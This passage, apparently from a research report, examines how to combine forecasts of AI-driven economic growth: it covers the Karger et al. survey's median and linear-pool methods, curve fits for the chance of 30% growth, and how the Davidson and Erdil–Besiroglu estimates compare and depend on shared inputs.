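Each respondent gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the average annual growth of the US economy over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Karger and colleagues combined these answers in two ways, for different purposes.

For their main results, the researchers took the weighted median of each percentile separately, because studies of quantile averaging suggest that such methods are more accurate. To show how much respondents disagreed, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three percentiles (a normal curve for growth) and averaged the curves, which is a linear pool.

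| Economists' forecasts of US growth, rapid AI progress | Median of the 90th percentiles | 90th percentile of the averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to 2030 | 5.5% | 6.42% |
| Five years to 2050 | 7.0% | 8.43% |

The averaged curves have the higher 90th percentile because they include the forecasts of the minority who expect much faster growth. The medians do not depend on how high those forecasts are. A quarter of the economists gave a 90th percentile of 10% or more for 2050, and if that entire quarter had answered 100%, the median would still have been 7.0%.

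The gap of 1.4 points is modest because the economists don't disagree very much. Disagreement between economists accounts for about a fifth of the variance in their overall forecasts for 2050, and the rest comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. For the pair of growth models centred on 2% and 35%, disagreement between the models accounts for 84% of the linear pool's variance. A rule that suits the survey could therefore be a poor way to combine the two models.

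The averaging also weights forecasters as the theory of the linear pool requires. Karger and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8.0% growth in it, and the other gives it 10% and expects 6.0%. With equal weights, the chance of the rapid scenario is 25%. Within that scenario, each forecaster's weight is proportional to the probability they gave it, so the first gets four fifths of the weight and the pooled growth figure is 7.6%, rather than the simple average of 7.0%. The same updating of weights made the linear pool consistent when growth passed 5%. Without this updating, the average across scenarios would be 3.40% instead of the 3.58% that comes from averaging the two forecasters' overall expectations.

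### What the survey implies about 30% growth

No group in the survey forecast growth near 30%, even under rapid progress. The AI experts were the most optimistic, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year for 2050 and a median 90th percentile of 9.3%. Karger and colleagues report that several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has before. The survey prominently displayed historical growth, which the researchers think may have anchored some respondents.

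The published linear pool can't give a probability for growth above 30%, because the researchers capped the averaged curves at 10%. They moved any probability above 10% to that value so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate the measured spread. The 90th percentile of the AI experts' averaged curves reached the cap, and some experts forecast growth well above it. The cap is reasonable for studying disagreement about ordinary growth, but it removes the part of the distribution that matters here. If one of the 64 economists who forecast growth in 2050 had given 30% as a 90th percentile, an uncapped average with equal weights would have put a probability of at least about 0.16% on growth above 30%.

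A forecaster who still wants a probability for 30% growth might fit a normal curve to the economists' combined percentiles under rapid progress, which are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. No normal curve passes exactly through all three, because the upper gap is wider than the lower one. The closest has a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and it misses each percentile by a third of a point or less. On that curve, 30% growth is about 11 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of roughly one in 10^29.

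Other curves fit the same answers just as well. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, can pass through all three percentiles exactly if it starts at −5.25% instead of zero. A Student's t curve with two degrees of freedom can match them as closely as the normal curve does. The table shows each curve's result pooled with Davidson's rounded 30% at equal weights.

| Curve fitted to 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% | Chance of growth above 30% | Logarithmic pool with 30% | Linear pool with 30% |
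|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | About one in 10^29 | About one in 300 trillion | 15.0% |
| Shifted lognormal | About one in 18 million | 0.015% | 15.0% |
| Student's t, two degrees of freedom | 0.18% | 2.7% | 15.1% |

The economists' answers are identical in all three rows, so the choice of curve determines the result of the logarithmic pool, as it would with the older survey. A statistician looking for a convenient fit usually makes that choice. The normal curve is also very sensitive to small changes in the answers. The AI experts' percentiles are 2.3%, 5.3% and 9.3%, and a normal curve fitted to them puts the chance of 30% growth at about one in 4 × 10^18. That is billions of times higher than the economists' figure, although the two groups' 90th percentiles are only 2.3 percentage points apart.

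The last two columns of the table are sensitivity tests and should not be used as forecasts, because the survey and Davidson address different questions. The survey covers the United States, and its later question covers only the five years to 2050. A five-year average can also hide a short burst of growth. If growth were 3.5% for four years and 30% for one, the average would be 8.3%, just below the 90th percentile of the economists' averaged curves. Probably few economists had such a path in mind, but their answers do not rule it out.

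### What the forecasts share and leave out

| Forecast | Event | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World output per person grows by over 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | Weighted averages and products of stages | About 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output is at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, by 2100 | Judgement after reviewing arguments | About 50% |
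| Potlogea and Ho | Growth above 30% a year this century | None | Below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated |
| Karger and colleagues | Average US growth over five years, to 2030 and to 2050 | Medians of percentiles, and averaged curves | No probability for 30% growth |

None of the four used a logarithmic pool. For mutually exclusive cases, such as AI arriving or not, or progress being slow or rapid, both Davidson and Karger et al. weighted each case by its probability and summed the results. To combine people's opinions about a single quantity, Karger et al. preferred medians, and they explain that choice. Davidson explains his weights but not why he averaged probabilities instead of log odds. The rule made little difference to his result, so he had little reason to discuss it.

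The forecasts are also for different events. Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year of 30% growth, while Davidson requires more than a decade of it. One year of such growth is at least as likely as more than a decade of it, so the difference in definition may explain part of the gap between 50% and 30%. Averaging the two figures gives 40% under the linear rule and 39.6% under the logarithmic one, but neither is the probability of a clearly defined event.

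The forecasts are also not independent. Davidson puts the most weight on Cotra's framework, which draws on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same estimate to calculate the cost of an AI worker. If that estimate is much too low, both probabilities are probably too high, and pooling them would not correct the error. Davidson also commented on Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and Open Philanthropy, which employed him, helped to fund both their paper and the 2026 survey. These connections don't make any of the numbers wrong, but they do make agreement among the forecasts weaker evidence.

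The largest omission is that economists who doubt explosive growth have mostly not given explicit probabilities for it, as Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu do. They have instead supplied percentiles for ordinary growth, from which other people have extrapolated. Asking the 69 economists for the chance that world output grows by more than 30% in any year before 2100 would have given a direct answer, without anyone having to choose a curve to extend their percentiles.
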